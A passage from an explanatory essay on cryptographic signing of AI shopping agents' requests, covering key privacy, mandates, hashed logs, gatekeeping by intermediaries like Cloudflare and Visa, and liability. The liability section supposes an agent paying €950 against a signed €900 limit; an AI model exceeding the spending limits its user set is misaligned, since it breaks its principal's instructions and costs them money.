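Anyone who signs requests with their own key can be tracked across sites, since every site they visit can recognise the key. Meunier and Major therefore advise providers to use keys that represent a company or a role rather than a particular person. If thousands of customers share the shopping agent's key, the shop can use it to identify the service that sent the order but not the customer who placed it. The draft does not offer anonymity to providers, and Meunier and Major say that those who want to stay unidentified should not use it.

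Authorisation is harder to keep private, because its purpose is to connect an action to a person. The shop needs an address and a payment anyway, but a mandate could reveal more than that, for example if the photojournalist had written that he wanted the lens for a protest on Saturday. WITNESS's filmmaker faced a similar risk because her software attached her name to her files. A mandate should therefore state the limits on what the agent may do without giving the user's reasons.

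Logs may be the most sensitive records, since they can hold the whole conversation that led to an action. A provider can publish only the hashes and keep the entries private. It should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, or an outsider could guess a short entry such as "bought lens, €850" and test the guess against the published hash. The provider can then delete old conversations on schedule and keep the hashes, but an auditor could no longer see what the deleted entries contained.

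### Large intermediaries

A site can check signatures itself, but many will leave this to the company that already protects them from unwanted traffic. One such company, Cloudflare, serves a large share of the web, employs one of the draft's two authors and works with Visa on its scheme. Since August 2025 it has kept its own list of agents whose signatures it recognises. Critics worry that a few such companies will decide which agents can use the web, and that a new developer will need their approval even if no one has complained about its agent.

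The signature method lets any developer publish a key on its own domain without paying a certificate authority or waiting for certification, which makes it considerably more open than C2PA's trust list. *Registry and Signature Agent card* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a common format for describing signing agents. Its proposed registry would list the addresses where providers publish their keys, so sites would still fetch the keys directly from providers.

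The critics are right to watch the default settings, though. A small shop is unlikely to write its own rules for agents, so if its proxy blocks every agent that isn't on a list, an open standard won't help a developer whose agent was left off. Visa's scheme concentrates power more visibly, because Visa chooses the agents. But Visa has a better reason to choose, because payment companies already vet the businesses that use their networks and deal with the fraud that gets through. A proxy that decides who may read a news site has no comparable role in dealing with what happens afterwards.

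### Who is responsible

In Philadelphia, one company had developed the model, run it and written its instructions, so the police knew whom to blame. Buying the lens involves at least four parties: the photojournalist, the agent's provider, the shop and the bank. There may be more, as in Meunier and Major's example of an agent that uses a remote browser run by another company. The agent and the browser can both sign the request, and the site can confirm that the browser forwarded something the agent had signed. Meunier and Major point out that this doesn't show that the agent authorised the browser to act for it, and they leave delegation to a future specification.

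Signed records would settle the simplest disputes. If the agent paid €950 against a signed limit of €900, the mandate and the payment show that it broke its instructions. If it bought the lens with the wrong mount for €890, the parties would still have to argue about who should have noticed, even though every signature is valid. The photojournalist can show the condition he set, the provider can point to the shop's misleading page, and the shop can show a valid order.

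Signing may also deter the providers who most need watching. A signature makes a provider easier to find and blame, so a company with poor controls has less reason to sign than a careful one, unless shops refuse unsigned orders. Lingo Telecom's settlement over the fake Biden calls at least suggests that regulators will pursue a company for careless attestation as well as for the act itself. Card networks could assign liability for agents' purchases sooner than the courts, since they already decide by contract whether the shop or the bank bears the cost of a disputed payment, and could add the agent's provider as a third option.
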